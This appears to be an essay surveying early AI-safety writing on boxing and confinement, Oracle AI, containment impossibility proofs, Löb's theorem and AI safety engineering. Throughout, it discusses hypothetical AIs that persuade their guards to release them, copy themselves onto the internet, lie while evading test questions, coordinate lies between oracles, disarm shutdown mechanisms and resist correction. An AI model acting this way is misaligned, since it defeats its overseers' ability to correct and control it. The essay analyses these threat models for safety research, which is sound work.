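In "Leakproofing the singularity", Yampolskiy wrote that the protocol of the experiments showed them to be "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". A commenter raised this passage under lukeprog's *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012), a LessWrong post announcing the symposium. Another commenter, gwern, replied that, judging from discussions on the SL4 mailing list, this "was the whole point".

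The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Yudkowsky had already called the results of his AI-box trials "strictly anecdotal evidence". He designed the trials to answer people who said that nothing could persuade them to let an AI out, and one counterexample is enough for that. But no number of such trials could prove that confinement is impossible, because that claim covers every possible box, including boxes with no gatekeeper to persuade.

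Yampolskiy himself was not consistent about this. In the Thessaloniki paper he credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating that human-level intelligence is enough to escape from an AI box. At most, this is true of a box whose guard talks freely with the AI and can also release it. Yudkowsky's trials are a good reason to prevent free conversation, as the safe-question protocol does, but they are not evidence that the protocol would fail.

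### A prison that leaks

Yampolskiy made a modest case for confinement in the Thessaloniki paper. He pointed out that, despite the scepticism, nobody had mathematically proved that people could not restrict a superintelligence for long. He compared confinement to prisons, which make society safer even though some people have escaped from maximum-security ones. He expected the method to help most in the early stages of truly intelligent machines. He also thought mainstream scientists would accept it more readily than most other proposals, because well-funded fields such as network security and encryption already worked on related problems.

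The comparison with a prison works best for an AI about as capable as its guards. Police can catch most escaped prisoners, but people might never recapture a superintelligence that had copied itself across the internet, so a failure rate that is tolerable for a prison might be fatal for AI confinement. The risk also accumulates, so a box with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year has a 27 per cent chance of failing within three years and a 65 per cent chance within ten. Such a box could be worth having if people needed three years to find something better, but they could not rely on it indefinitely.

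Yet Yampolskiy also argued that people should never let the AI out. Chalmers praised his article but was not sure that he agreed with this rule. He wrote that as technology progresses, someone will probably produce an unconfined AI that surpasses humans, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. He saw confinement as a way to find out which AIs were fit to be released.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warned in *The AGI Containment Problem* that testing an AGI may itself be dangerous. They expected careful teams to test an AGI thoroughly before using it, but an AGI with quite natural goals could have reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Four years after "Leakproofing the singularity", Yampolskiy was still treating a secure container as something researchers could work towards.

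### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, offered the kind of proof that Yampolskiy had said was missing. It defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting whenever acting would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, which the paper calls Harm, that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm people.

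Their proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s, which showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. If a programmer had such a procedure, she could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop and stopping if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no procedure can be right about all programs.

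Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T will ever finish.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something that harms people.
3. If T finishes, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. Apply the test for harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
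5. The test would therefore settle the question for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So no such test exists.

To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. Confining it would then require a test that works for every program, and no such test can exist.

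The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests, as researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They traced the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property. But guards only need to know about one particular program. Engineers can work out what a specific program will do, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

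CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since designers could build an AI that does not. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose the ones that serve some purpose.

The proof also requires a test that never makes a mistake, stopping every harmful program and letting every harmless one through. A cautious guard could instead refuse to run any program it was unsure about. Given HaltHarm, it would find the harmful step in the code and refuse to run the program, without needing to know whether T ever finishes. This policy would block some harmless programs, which makes the AI less useful but no more dangerous. The proof even assumes that isolation works, since it treats T as unable to hurt anyone while cut off from the outside world.

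Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could exist, with an error rate as small as one likes but never zero. They also note that people already run billions of programs on connected computers without any formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt whether this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Formal verification, which checks mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, works only for very restricted programs, and they argue that such programs could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change.

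This worry about how useful a checkable AI could be is serious, and CSER agrees that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice, but the halting problem does not settle how much such an AI could do. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider accepts the proof and four other arguments for impossibility, but still recommends imperfect containment, with monitoring and human oversight to catch harmful behaviour before it escalates. The theorem does not refute Yampolskiy's proposed prison either, since he never claimed it would be perfect.

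### Yampolskiy's later position

By then, however, Yampolskiy himself had become more pessimistic. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argued that it is impossible for people to consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than themselves, even if they know its goals. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concluded that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer, never completely safe. He described restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and other limits on what an AI can do as temporary measures at best.

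He also reversed the burden of proof. In 2012 he defended confinement partly on the ground that nobody had proved it impossible. In 2022 he objected that nobody had proved a superintelligence could be controlled, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. The lack of a proof doesn't settle the question either way. The 2022 paper also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

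Yampolskiy's conclusion depends heavily on his standard, which is complete safety in the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that anything less is insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, and that some control of more advanced systems may be possible in certain situations. He still expected confinement to be temporary, as he always had, but he no longer thought that the time it provided could lead to a complete solution.

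Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy could only argue about how often confinement would fail. In 2026, AI developers test their models in restricted environments and publish how often the models overstep the limits.

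## Oracle AI: limiting a system to answering questions

An Oracle AI would only answer questions, because either a physical box or its own goals limited it to that role, so the idea is broader than confinement. Even a box that never leaked would have to let answers out to be useful. Bostrom had suggested the idea informally for years before he and two Oxford colleagues analysed it in a journal article.

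### Bostrom's suggestion

In his Thessaloniki paper, Yampolskiy credited the idea to Bostrom and cited a 2008 LessWrong page, which is Yudkowsky's essay on when to defer to experts, *The Rhythm of Disagreement*. In it, Yudkowsky recalls that Bostrom once asked him whether it would make sense to build an AI that only answered questions, and then ask it about Friendly AI. Bostrom gives his own position in a comment below the essay.

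Bostrom had already described the idea in December 2005, in a message to the SL4 mailing list, *Re: Passive AI* (Bostrom, 2005). He thought an oracle's goal might be easier to write down than Yudkowsky's proposal, then under discussion, that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. His sample instruction told the AI to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using certain circuits and sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. People could ask it for a cancer drug or for advice on building more ambitious AI, and they would learn what a superintelligence expected to happen before they did anything irreversible.

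Michael Wilson, the list member Bostrom was answering, also thought an oracle would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI, but still "tremendously dangerous". Anyone who carries out an AI's plan lets it change the world through them. Wilson thought it naive to make an oracle public, because some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI that served his personal goals. Bostrom agreed that only some people should have the right to ask questions, but pointed out that every design raises the problem of who controls the first AGI. An unwise owner might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but without an oracle the same person would presumably build an unsafe AI that acted directly.

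### Why an oracle needs goals

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, though people who propose oracles often say it would not. The AI has to choose which information to gather, which methods to try and which of countless possible replies to give, and it may have to improve its own code. Making these choices requires some standard for ranking the options. He thought people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it takes a highly evolved brain.

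The standard for judging an oracle's answers can be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. An AI that maximizes the accuracy of its answers can always benefit from more computers, and Bostrom agreed that it might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. An AI that maximizes the number of questions it answers might, in Yudkowsky's example, fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions.

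An oracle AI with the goal of affecting the world only through its answers could not achieve it, because any physical machine has other effects. Its spinning hard drive, for example, exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything outside the room. If every such effect counts as infinitely bad, all the AI's options are equally bad and the goal gives it no basis for choosing among them. The designers therefore have to specify which effects matter, which requires some of the knowledge of human values that building an oracle was supposed to make unnecessary.

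However, a system can have a goal in this sense without seeking anything from the outside world. A chess program ranks millions of moves, but its standard applies only to positions on a board, so it has no reason to seize more computers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that a very capable AI could likewise be a tool that calculates what people ask for and leaves the decisions to them. But people would want to ask an oracle about the world, including what would happen if they took its advice. To answer that, it would have to treat its own answers as causes and compare their effects. Whether it would then choose answers for their effects depends on its design, and neither side could settle this by argument alone.

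Yudkowsky and Bostrom ended up with fairly similar views. In his comment, Bostrom wrote that specifying constraints against catastrophic side effects might be substantially easier than solving the Friendly AI problem in general. He wasn't sure, but no argument had yet persuaded him otherwise. Yudkowsky still denied that an oracle would save any theoretical work. But he came to think that an oracle designed to the full standards of Friendly AI might be a safer starting point in practice, and he said he reconsidered the idea every year or so.

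### Limits on what an oracle can do

In *Thinking inside the box* (*Minds and Machines*, 2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the precautions into limits on an oracle's capability (what it can do or find out) and limits on its motivation (what it tries to do). The simplest limit on capability is a physical box, which leaves the oracle able to influence the world only through its answers. Several other precautions are meant to make those answers less dangerous.

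The operators could reset the oracle after each question so that it could not remember them or learn their weaknesses. But they would have to explain everything again before each follow-up question, and they would still remember its answers. If an answer leads them to ask a particular question a week later, the oracle has influenced a later session. So a reset offers little protection against an oracle whose goals extend beyond the current session.

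Another precaution uses nested simulated worlds. Chalmers wanted to use a simulation to observe how AIs behaved, whereas here the purpose is to leave the oracle unsure whether it has reached the real world. If it misbehaves in a simulation, people shut it down, so it has a reason to behave as long as it thinks it might be in one. Suppose it puts the chance of being in a simulation at 99 per cent and would lose one unit of whatever it values if shut down. If it would gain 50 units by escaping into the real world, misbehaving has an expected value of 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1, or about −0.5, so it behaves. If it would gain 200 units, the expected value is about +1, so it misbehaves. This precaution is therefore weakest against an oracle with very ambitious goals. It also fails if the oracle finds a flaw that distinguishes the simulations from reality.

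Operators could also mix in questions whose answers they already know. If one question in ten is such a test and the oracle can't tell which, an oracle that lies 20 times has only a 12 per cent chance of avoiding detection (0.9 to the power of 20), but one that needs to lie only once has a 90 per cent chance. A question worth lying about is also likely to be one that people could not have answered, so it may not resemble the tests.

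Finally, people could build several oracles, keep them apart and compare their answers. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so oracles that lied independently would probably contradict each other. But they might not need to communicate to tell the same lie. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1960 book on strategy the Oxford paper cites, observed that people who cannot talk to each other often coordinate by choosing whatever option stands out. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main station. Oracles with similar designs and goals could find the most obvious useful lie in the same way.

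This precaution also works poorly with Yampolskiy's safe questions. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two lying oracles would agree without any coordination, and comparing their answers would reveal a lie only if at least one oracle was honest. Longer answers make it harder for lying oracles to agree, but give each oracle more opportunity to manipulate its readers.

In 2007, Armstrong had proposed another way of using several AIs, in which people would build a chain of them, each somewhat less powerful than the one above it, down to about the human level. People could then monitor the most powerful AI indirectly. Yampolskiy reports that Armstrong admitted that meaning could get lost between the levels and that an AI might be unable to judge whether a more intelligent one was trustworthy. In such cases, Armstrong wanted people to shut down the whole chain and start again.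 Yampolskiy objected that the proposal replaced a very difficult problem with an even harder one involving many systems.

### Limits on what an oracle wants

If these precautions can fail whenever an oracle wants to get around them, it would be better to build one that does not want to. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom stress that intelligence does not automatically bring good motives. People want survival, autonomy, pleasure, company and countless other things to some extent, and a randomly chosen motivation would completely disregard at least half of these preferences.

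Designers could write the oracle's goals as rules, but even an apparently simple rule can leave a lot open. Under Bostrom's sample instruction from 2005, an oracle that may use only "these circuits" might persuade someone to build a second machine, which could then do the work without breaking the rule. It could also become unclear what a goal refers to if the designers define it in terms of one picture of the physical world and the oracle later discovers a better one. The Oxford paper cites Peter de Blanc's 2011 attempt to formalise such changes.

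Designers could instead train the oracle by rewarding good answers, so they would need to recognise a good answer but not define one. But the oracle might learn something that fits all the training examples and isn't what its trainers meant. The paper compares this problem to overfitting in ordinary machine learning. For instance, an oracle rewarded whenever its trainers are satisfied could learn either to tell the truth or to say whatever satisfies people. It would behave the same way in both cases as long as the trainers can recognise the truth.

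Armstrong had described a narrower idea in a 2010 technical report, which is to make an AI indifferent to a particular event. Suppose that engineers put explosives under its hardware as a last resort. An AI that expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it survives, and none if the explosives go off, has a reason to disarm them. The designers could change its goal so that an explosion brings a compensation of exactly 100 units. It would then gain nothing by disarming the explosives or setting them off. But it would also have no reason to keep them working, and the designers would have to keep the compensation correct as the AI's expectations changed.

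Still, an oracle's motivation might be easier to get right than that of an AI that acts freely. *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of Hitler and Gandhi, who would never agree on what an AI should do with the world but could agree on instructing it to stay inside the box and answer questions accurately. A commenter objected that nobody would want Hitler's oracle to explain how to engineer a deadly bioweapon. The reply was that people would want someone else's oracle to refuse certain questions, but that different people would want much the same behavior from their own. The example therefore supports the claim that an oracle is easier to design, but not that it would be safe for just anyone to own one.

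### How much safer an oracle would be

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Armstrong's chapter in the Thessaloniki volume, *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013), goes further and claims, as does his paper with Yampolskiy, that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs. An unrestricted AI with the same abilities and goals as an oracle can also answer questions, so it has every means of causing harm that the oracle has, and many others. People can also add precautions such as resets or test questions to an oracle.

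The comparison is less clear when people's behaviour is considered. A laboratory might build an oracle when it would not dare to build the same AI unrestricted, or might check the AI's goals less carefully because it trusts the box. A careless laboratory with an oracle could then be in more danger than a careful one that built neither. The claim that oracles are strictly safer therefore supports restricting an AI that somebody will build anyway, but it is a weaker reason for building an oracle in the first place.

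### The temptation to release it and the habit of obeying it

Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that even if an oracle worked as intended, its owners would be tempted to turn it into an AI that acts by itself, because it would then achieve more for them. Their survey's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to its competitors, so traders would probably use any advance in AI without keeping people in control of each decision. Weapons are another example, since some missile defense systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Armed forces also had reason to reduce human control further, because remotely piloted aircraft need constant communication, which an enemy can jam.

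These pressures are strong where seconds matter but weaker elsewhere. If an oracle suggests a drug and the trials take three years, a company loses almost nothing by having people spend a month checking the suggestion. But a single impatient owner would be enough to produce an unrestricted AI. An oracle can already work out plans, so the owner would only have to connect its answers to something that carries them out.

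The other objection is that people would come to obey the oracle even if they officially made all the decisions. They might lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check its advice. The survey cites a discussion of APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors on intensive care patients. As doctors came to trust it, they might begin to act on its recommendations automatically, and challenging it could become difficult. Officials who follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame would have an even better excuse if they followed a superintelligence. Soldiers already used robots that pointed out enemy snipers' positions, and a soldier who always fires where the robot points is in effect obeying it.

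Even careful people could come to defer to an oracle. Suppose that an oracle answers a yes-or-no medical question correctly 99 per cent of the time, a doctor does so 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the oracle is right 11 times out of 12, so a sensible doctor would follow it. A hospital that insisted on human judgement would have worse results. But if the oracle had been waiting for a chance to mislead people, the doctor would follow its misleading answer too, and after years of deferring might no longer have the skill to notice the error.

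Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that oracles could be a useful step towards AIs that can safely act for themselves, but not a solution on their own. The Oxford paper's precautions do little about either objection, because they guard against what the oracle might do to its owners, and in both cases the owners themselves give up control.

### The Oxford paper and Yampolskiy's

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity*, published the same year as the Oxford paper, also addressed the problem that a useful AI must communicate with people. In his Thessaloniki paper he had described a range of possible oracles, from one that answers any question to one that can only reply "yes", "no" or "unknown" on a single topic. His safe questions belong at the narrow end of that range.

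The two papers are otherwise quite different. Yampolskiy, a security researcher, began with Lampson's work on programs that leak information, assumed that the AI might be hostile and wrote a protocol for limiting what it could say. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom compared many precautions without settling on one procedure, and gave much of their attention to the AI's goals. They drew on game theory, research on human judgement and Yudkowsky's writings. Their paper cites neither Lampson's article nor anything by Yampolskiy, although he had already cited both Bostrom's idea of an oracle and Armstrong's chain of AIs.

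"Thinking Inside the Box" considers how to make an AI safe enough to give useful advice, which Yampolskiy's protocol mostly prevents an AI from doing. However, an auditor can check that an AI has sent only one bit by looking at its output, while "Thinking Inside the Box" offers no comparable test for whether an oracle wants what its designers intended.

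## AI safety engineering as an alternative to machine ethics

In the shorter of his two Thessaloniki papers, Yampolskiy proposed a new science of safety engineering. He challenged other researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even after repeatedly improving themselves, which is a stronger requirement than passing a test of their goals. He thought machine ethics was the wrong way to achieve this.

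*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) expanded the conference paper for the philosophy journal *Topoi* and slightly changed its aim. In 2011 Yampolskiy wanted machines that could prove their own safety. The goal in the 2012 abstract is machines with "human-friendly values that they provably retain", which is very close to what Yudkowsky had been calling Friendly AI for a decade.

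### The case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy and Fox complained that most papers on machine ethics did little more than argue over which human school of ethics to install in machines. Their examples include Kantian, utilitarian and Jewish proposals. They did not expect this debate to be settled, because moral norms differ between societies and individuals, so no single code would satisfy humanity as a whole.

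Yampolskiy and Fox also thought machine ethics focused on the wrong machines. The field dealt with machines of roughly human intelligence or below, which ordinary incentives might be enough to control. Hanson had argued that people need robots to obey the law and respect property, and needn't care much what else the robots want. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted this for an early period of near-human machines with humanlike minds, but argued that a superintelligence could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and that people would have nothing to offer it in trade.

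They considered whether such a machine could earn trust by displaying its source code, which humans cannot do. This works only while people can read the code better than the machine can disguise its intentions. Once they no longer can, a convincing display of benevolence would do more harm than no display.

Their third complaint was about the Moral Turing Test, which the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had discussed in 2000. A judge talks about morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Yampolskiy and Fox objected that the test measures how well a machine predicts people's moral answers, when what matters is whether it acts on them.

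### What the machine ethicists could answer

Some of this criticism was unfair. Allen, Varner and Zinser had seen the problem themselves, and suggested that judges could compare what the machine and the person actually did. They also noted that people often act badly by their own standards, so imitating them is a poor goal. Yampolskiy and Fox make the same point, citing their article. No test of behaviour, including a comparison of actions, is enough against a machine that behaves well only while people are watching.

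The complaint about human-level machines is less relevant to simpler systems that will be installed soon. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had built a program that learned, from ethicists' verdicts on a few cases, when a health worker should challenge a patient who refuses treatment. The rule it learned was to challenge the patient if the decision is not fully autonomous and would cause some harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit. Hospitals were already facing this question, which does not involve superintelligence.

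The philosopher James Moor had also classified machines by their relation to ethics. At one end he put full ethical agents, which deliberate about right and wrong as people do. Yampolskiy and Fox say that nobody needs those. But Moor also described implicit ethical agents, such as an aircraft's autopilot, which engineers build to avoid harm. Under his classification, Yampolskiy's safety engineering is one kind of machine ethics.

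Researchers at the Singularity Institute also kept the term "machine ethics". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) looked for a machine ethics suitable for an intelligence explosion and recommended theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions. Yampolskiy and Fox list Friendly AI as a variety of machine ethics in their opening paragraph, and a few pages later recommend something much like it.

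Yampolskiy and Fox's alternative to machine ethics still raises the moral question they wanted to avoid. They say that a safe superintelligence needs a goal system covering the entire range of human values, since a machine that maximised only happiness might wire everyone's pleasure centres to an electrical supply. But people disagree about values, as they also argue, so somebody has to decide whose values to include and how to settle conflicts between them.

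Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, published a careful criticism of machine ethics in his 2014 article "Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics". He granted that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee such behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. Even a complete technical solution, he argued, would not ensure good results for society. For example, a perfectly polite machine can still put its users out of work.

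Unlike Yampolskiy, Brundage did not offer a rival discipline that would escape these limits, and it is hard to see how any discipline could. A safety engineer also has to say what counts as harm and predict a complicated world with limited computing power. Aircraft safety engineers do roughly what Brundage thought machine ethics could do, which is to make good behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

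### The grand challenge

Yampolskiy and Fox called their central problem the grand challenge of AI safety engineering. If an AI is as good as its human engineers at designing the next AI, the safety mechanism in the first design must still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human intervention. Ideally, each generation would also produce a proof of its own safety, and of the safety of any upgrade, for outsiders to check.

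Preserving a safety mechanism through many upgrades is extremely difficult. If each upgrade independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the mechanism, the chance that it survives 1,000 upgrades is about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per upgrade. Yampolskiy and Fox feared that errors would increase with a system's complexity, perhaps exponentially, and that a single bug would invalidate any guarantee. A hardware fault could also introduce a bug after the design was finished.

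They concluded that the AI must want to cooperate and have safe, stable goals from the beginning, since a superintelligence would probably outwit any rule restricting its behaviour. One advantage they saw was that the AI would then help to preserve those goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had illustrated this point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it.

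But for the same reason, an AI with bad goals would resist having them corrected. A proof that a machine's values never change is reassuring only if the designers gave the first generation the right values, and in stating the challenge, Yampolskiy and Fox focus much more on keeping values than on choosing them.

Yampolskiy and Fox cite Hugo de Garis, Goertzel and Shane Legg for the view that the problem has no solution or that nobody could prove a solution correct. They do not refute this view, and they add a mathematical difficulty of their own.

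### Löb's theorem

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a consistent formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb showed:

If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The formula in brackets means "if T proves P, then P is true". To certify its own soundness, T would have to prove this formula for every statement P, including the false statement 0 = 1. But if T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

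The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's better-known result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves (□P → P) but does not prove P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the new system T*. Because T does not prove P, the addition causes no contradiction, so T* is consistent.
3. T* contains both "if T proves P, then P is true" and "P is false". It therefore proves that T does not prove P.
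4. But "T does not prove P" amounts to "T* is consistent", as in step 2. So T* has proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. The supposition in step 1 must be wrong.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it designs a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, it tries to prove that if the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. This is Löb's formula, where P means "this action is safe". The AI can therefore prove it only for actions it has already proved safe. It would have to do all of the successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building one.

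One workaround is for the AI to reason in T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, which lets it approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can approve only an AI that reasons in a still weaker system. An AI that starts with 1,000 layers of this assumption runs out of them after 1,000 generations, and Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a mechanism that would work for thousands of generations without a fixed limit.

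MIRI's August 2014 essay on AGI safety listed this "Löbian obstacle" among its open problems, along with a related puzzle called the procrastination paradox. In the puzzle, an AI must get a button pressed at some point, and may take any action that it can prove will lead to someone pressing it. It proves that its successor, which follows the same rule, will get the button pressed, so it does nothing. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

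Yampolskiy and Fox slightly overstated the problem when they wrote that Löb's theorem may make it impossible for an AI to prove safety properties about itself. The theorem prevents an AI from proving in general that its own reasoning is sound. A program can still prove that a particular piece of its code never deletes a file, and people can use a stronger system than the AI's to prove things about the AI. Any such proof also depends on how accurately it describes the real machine, which is why MIRI regarded formal proofs only as very strong evidence.

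### Wanting to cooperate inside a box

Yampolskiy and Fox said that no constraint would hold a superintelligence, but they also recommended confinement, including the safe-question protocol, with trained AI safety engineers reviewing the questions. These positions are consistent only if they apply at different times, which seems to be what Yampolskiy and Fox intended. They described boxing as a stopgap that could prove useful until superhuman intelligence arrives, and they expected expert review to reduce the risk mostly while the AI was still below human level.

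But they also thought that a roughly human-level machine would probably become superhuman soon afterwards. The box might then be useful only briefly, and that would be the only chance to find out whether the AI's cooperation was genuine. The box adds little if the AI does want to cooperate, and if it doesn't, the engineers have to discover this before the box stops working, from the behaviour of an AI that has every reason to seem cooperative. The combination still makes sense as insurance against mistakes in the AI's goals, provided that the mistakes show up early.

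### Earlier work on safe software agents

Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that some work in the new field had already begun, and cited several papers by the computer scientist Diana Gordon. They also mentioned an article by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington among the responses to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Gordon and the Washington researchers built mechanisms that a programmer could implement, though they were not thinking about superintelligence.

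*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told to reduce disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, the paper introduces a constraint called dont-disturb. The user writes down a condition, and the agent may not take any action that makes the condition false where it was true at the start. For example, the condition could be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape.

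The agent's planner checks each new action against every constraint. If deleting a paper would violate one, the planner looks for a way to avoid the violation, such as copying the paper to tape first. If it finds none, it must drop the action and look for another plan, even if this means disobeying the user. A weaker constraint, restore, requires the agent to tidy up when it has finished, for example by compressing files again, but direct orders override it.

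Dont-disturb requires the agent only to avoid breaking a condition, not to make it true everywhere. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint at once, so the constraints can never contradict each other. Weld and Etzioni deliberately left out most of the second half of Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not allow harm through inaction. They thought an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

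Their planner assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that only the agent changes that world, and that every action has a predictable result. The rule about files also has a loophole. An agent could free the disk by overwriting every file with an empty one. This would satisfy the planner's rule, because the files would still exist, but the user would lose all the data in them. Yampolskiy and Fox expected this kind of failure from rules, and an agent does not need to be superintelligent to cause it.

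*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) came closer to the grand challenge because its agents change themselves. An agent on another planet, for example, may have to alter its plan when conditions change, and the new plan may violate a safety property that engineers had checked before launch. Gordon, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, represented each plan as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. She used model checking, in which a program searches every state the plan can reach and reports any violation. Her agents repeated the check after every change and repaired any plan that failed.

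Checking from scratch after each change can be too slow, so she looked for ways to avoid it. Some kinds of change cannot break certain properties, so the agent can make them without a new check. For instance, a change that only removes options from a plan cannot introduce a forbidden sequence of actions. For other kinds of change, she wrote algorithms that recheck only the affected parts. In her experiments, one was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

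A machine that made only changes of the first kind would stay safe through thousands or millions of generations, because each change preserves the property. This is a small version of the grand challenge, and Gordon had introduced the idea in 1998. Her agents avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem because they change their plans but never the program that checks them.

The method does not extend easily to an AGI. Each additional agent multiplies the number of combined states, so her example of two rovers and a lander has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, while twenty agents with three states each would have about 3.5 billion. A self-improving AI would also have reason to rewrite its checker, and nobody can list its reachable states. Yampolskiy and Fox cited her work in one sentence and then moved on to sealed hardware. They might have learned more by asking which parts of her approach would still work in a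 more capable system.

### How much engineering there was

Ordinary safety engineers start by listing what can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a design piece by piece and asks what would happen if, say, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. The engineers then estimate how likely and how bad each failure is, add safeguards, and test or verify the result until the remaining risk is tolerable. *Safety engineering*, a chapter of a later AI safety textbook, applies the same approach to AI, using lessons from aircraft and nuclear power plants.

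Yampolskiy and Fox had no design to analyse, so they could not list its failures or estimate their probability. The reference list of *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) includes philosophers of ethics, science fiction and Yudkowsky's essays, but no handbook or standard of safety engineering. It also includes nothing by Nancy Leveson. Weld and Etzioni had cited her 1986 survey of software safety when they asked how their own work related to that field.

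Yampolskiy and Fox's most practical suggestion was to develop artimetrics, Yampolskiy's own specialism, which he had named with a colleague. Artimetrics uses behaviour and appearance to identify software agents, robots and avatars, including those that try to disguise themselves. They proposed developing it against malicious software and improving it as the attackers improved, until it might cope with more powerful AI. Engineers could test it against real opponents and measure the results, but it would help them recognise an AI much more than understand its goals.

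Work on AI safety engineering could have drawn on an existing tradition. In MIRI's 2014 interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox, a British medical AI researcher (not Joshua Fox), describes a project he set up in the early 1990s to design AI systems for safety-critical uses, and *Safe and Sound*, his 2000 book with Subrata Das. He thought HAZOP and model checking were probably good enough for simple household or hospital robots. But he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques would suffice for general intelligence, because such a system would face hazards its designers could not anticipate.

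Yampolskiy and Fox were partly right, since safety engineering for machines that redesign themselves could not simply copy the chemical industry. A decade later, *Safe AI* (2022) still describes traditional safety engineering as a practice for deterministic systems that do not evolve and that operate in well-defined surroundings. It recommends reducing uncertainty to a tolerable level. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), Yampolskiy required that no attack get past an AI's safety mechanisms, a standard few engineers would recognise, but added that it is unachievable.

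MIRI's 2014 essay separates research on verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from research on requirements, which works out what the specification should say. Both matter because a planner like Weld and Etzioni's can enforce a badly written rule without error. MIRI worked mostly on requirements, partly because far fewer people worked on them than on verification.

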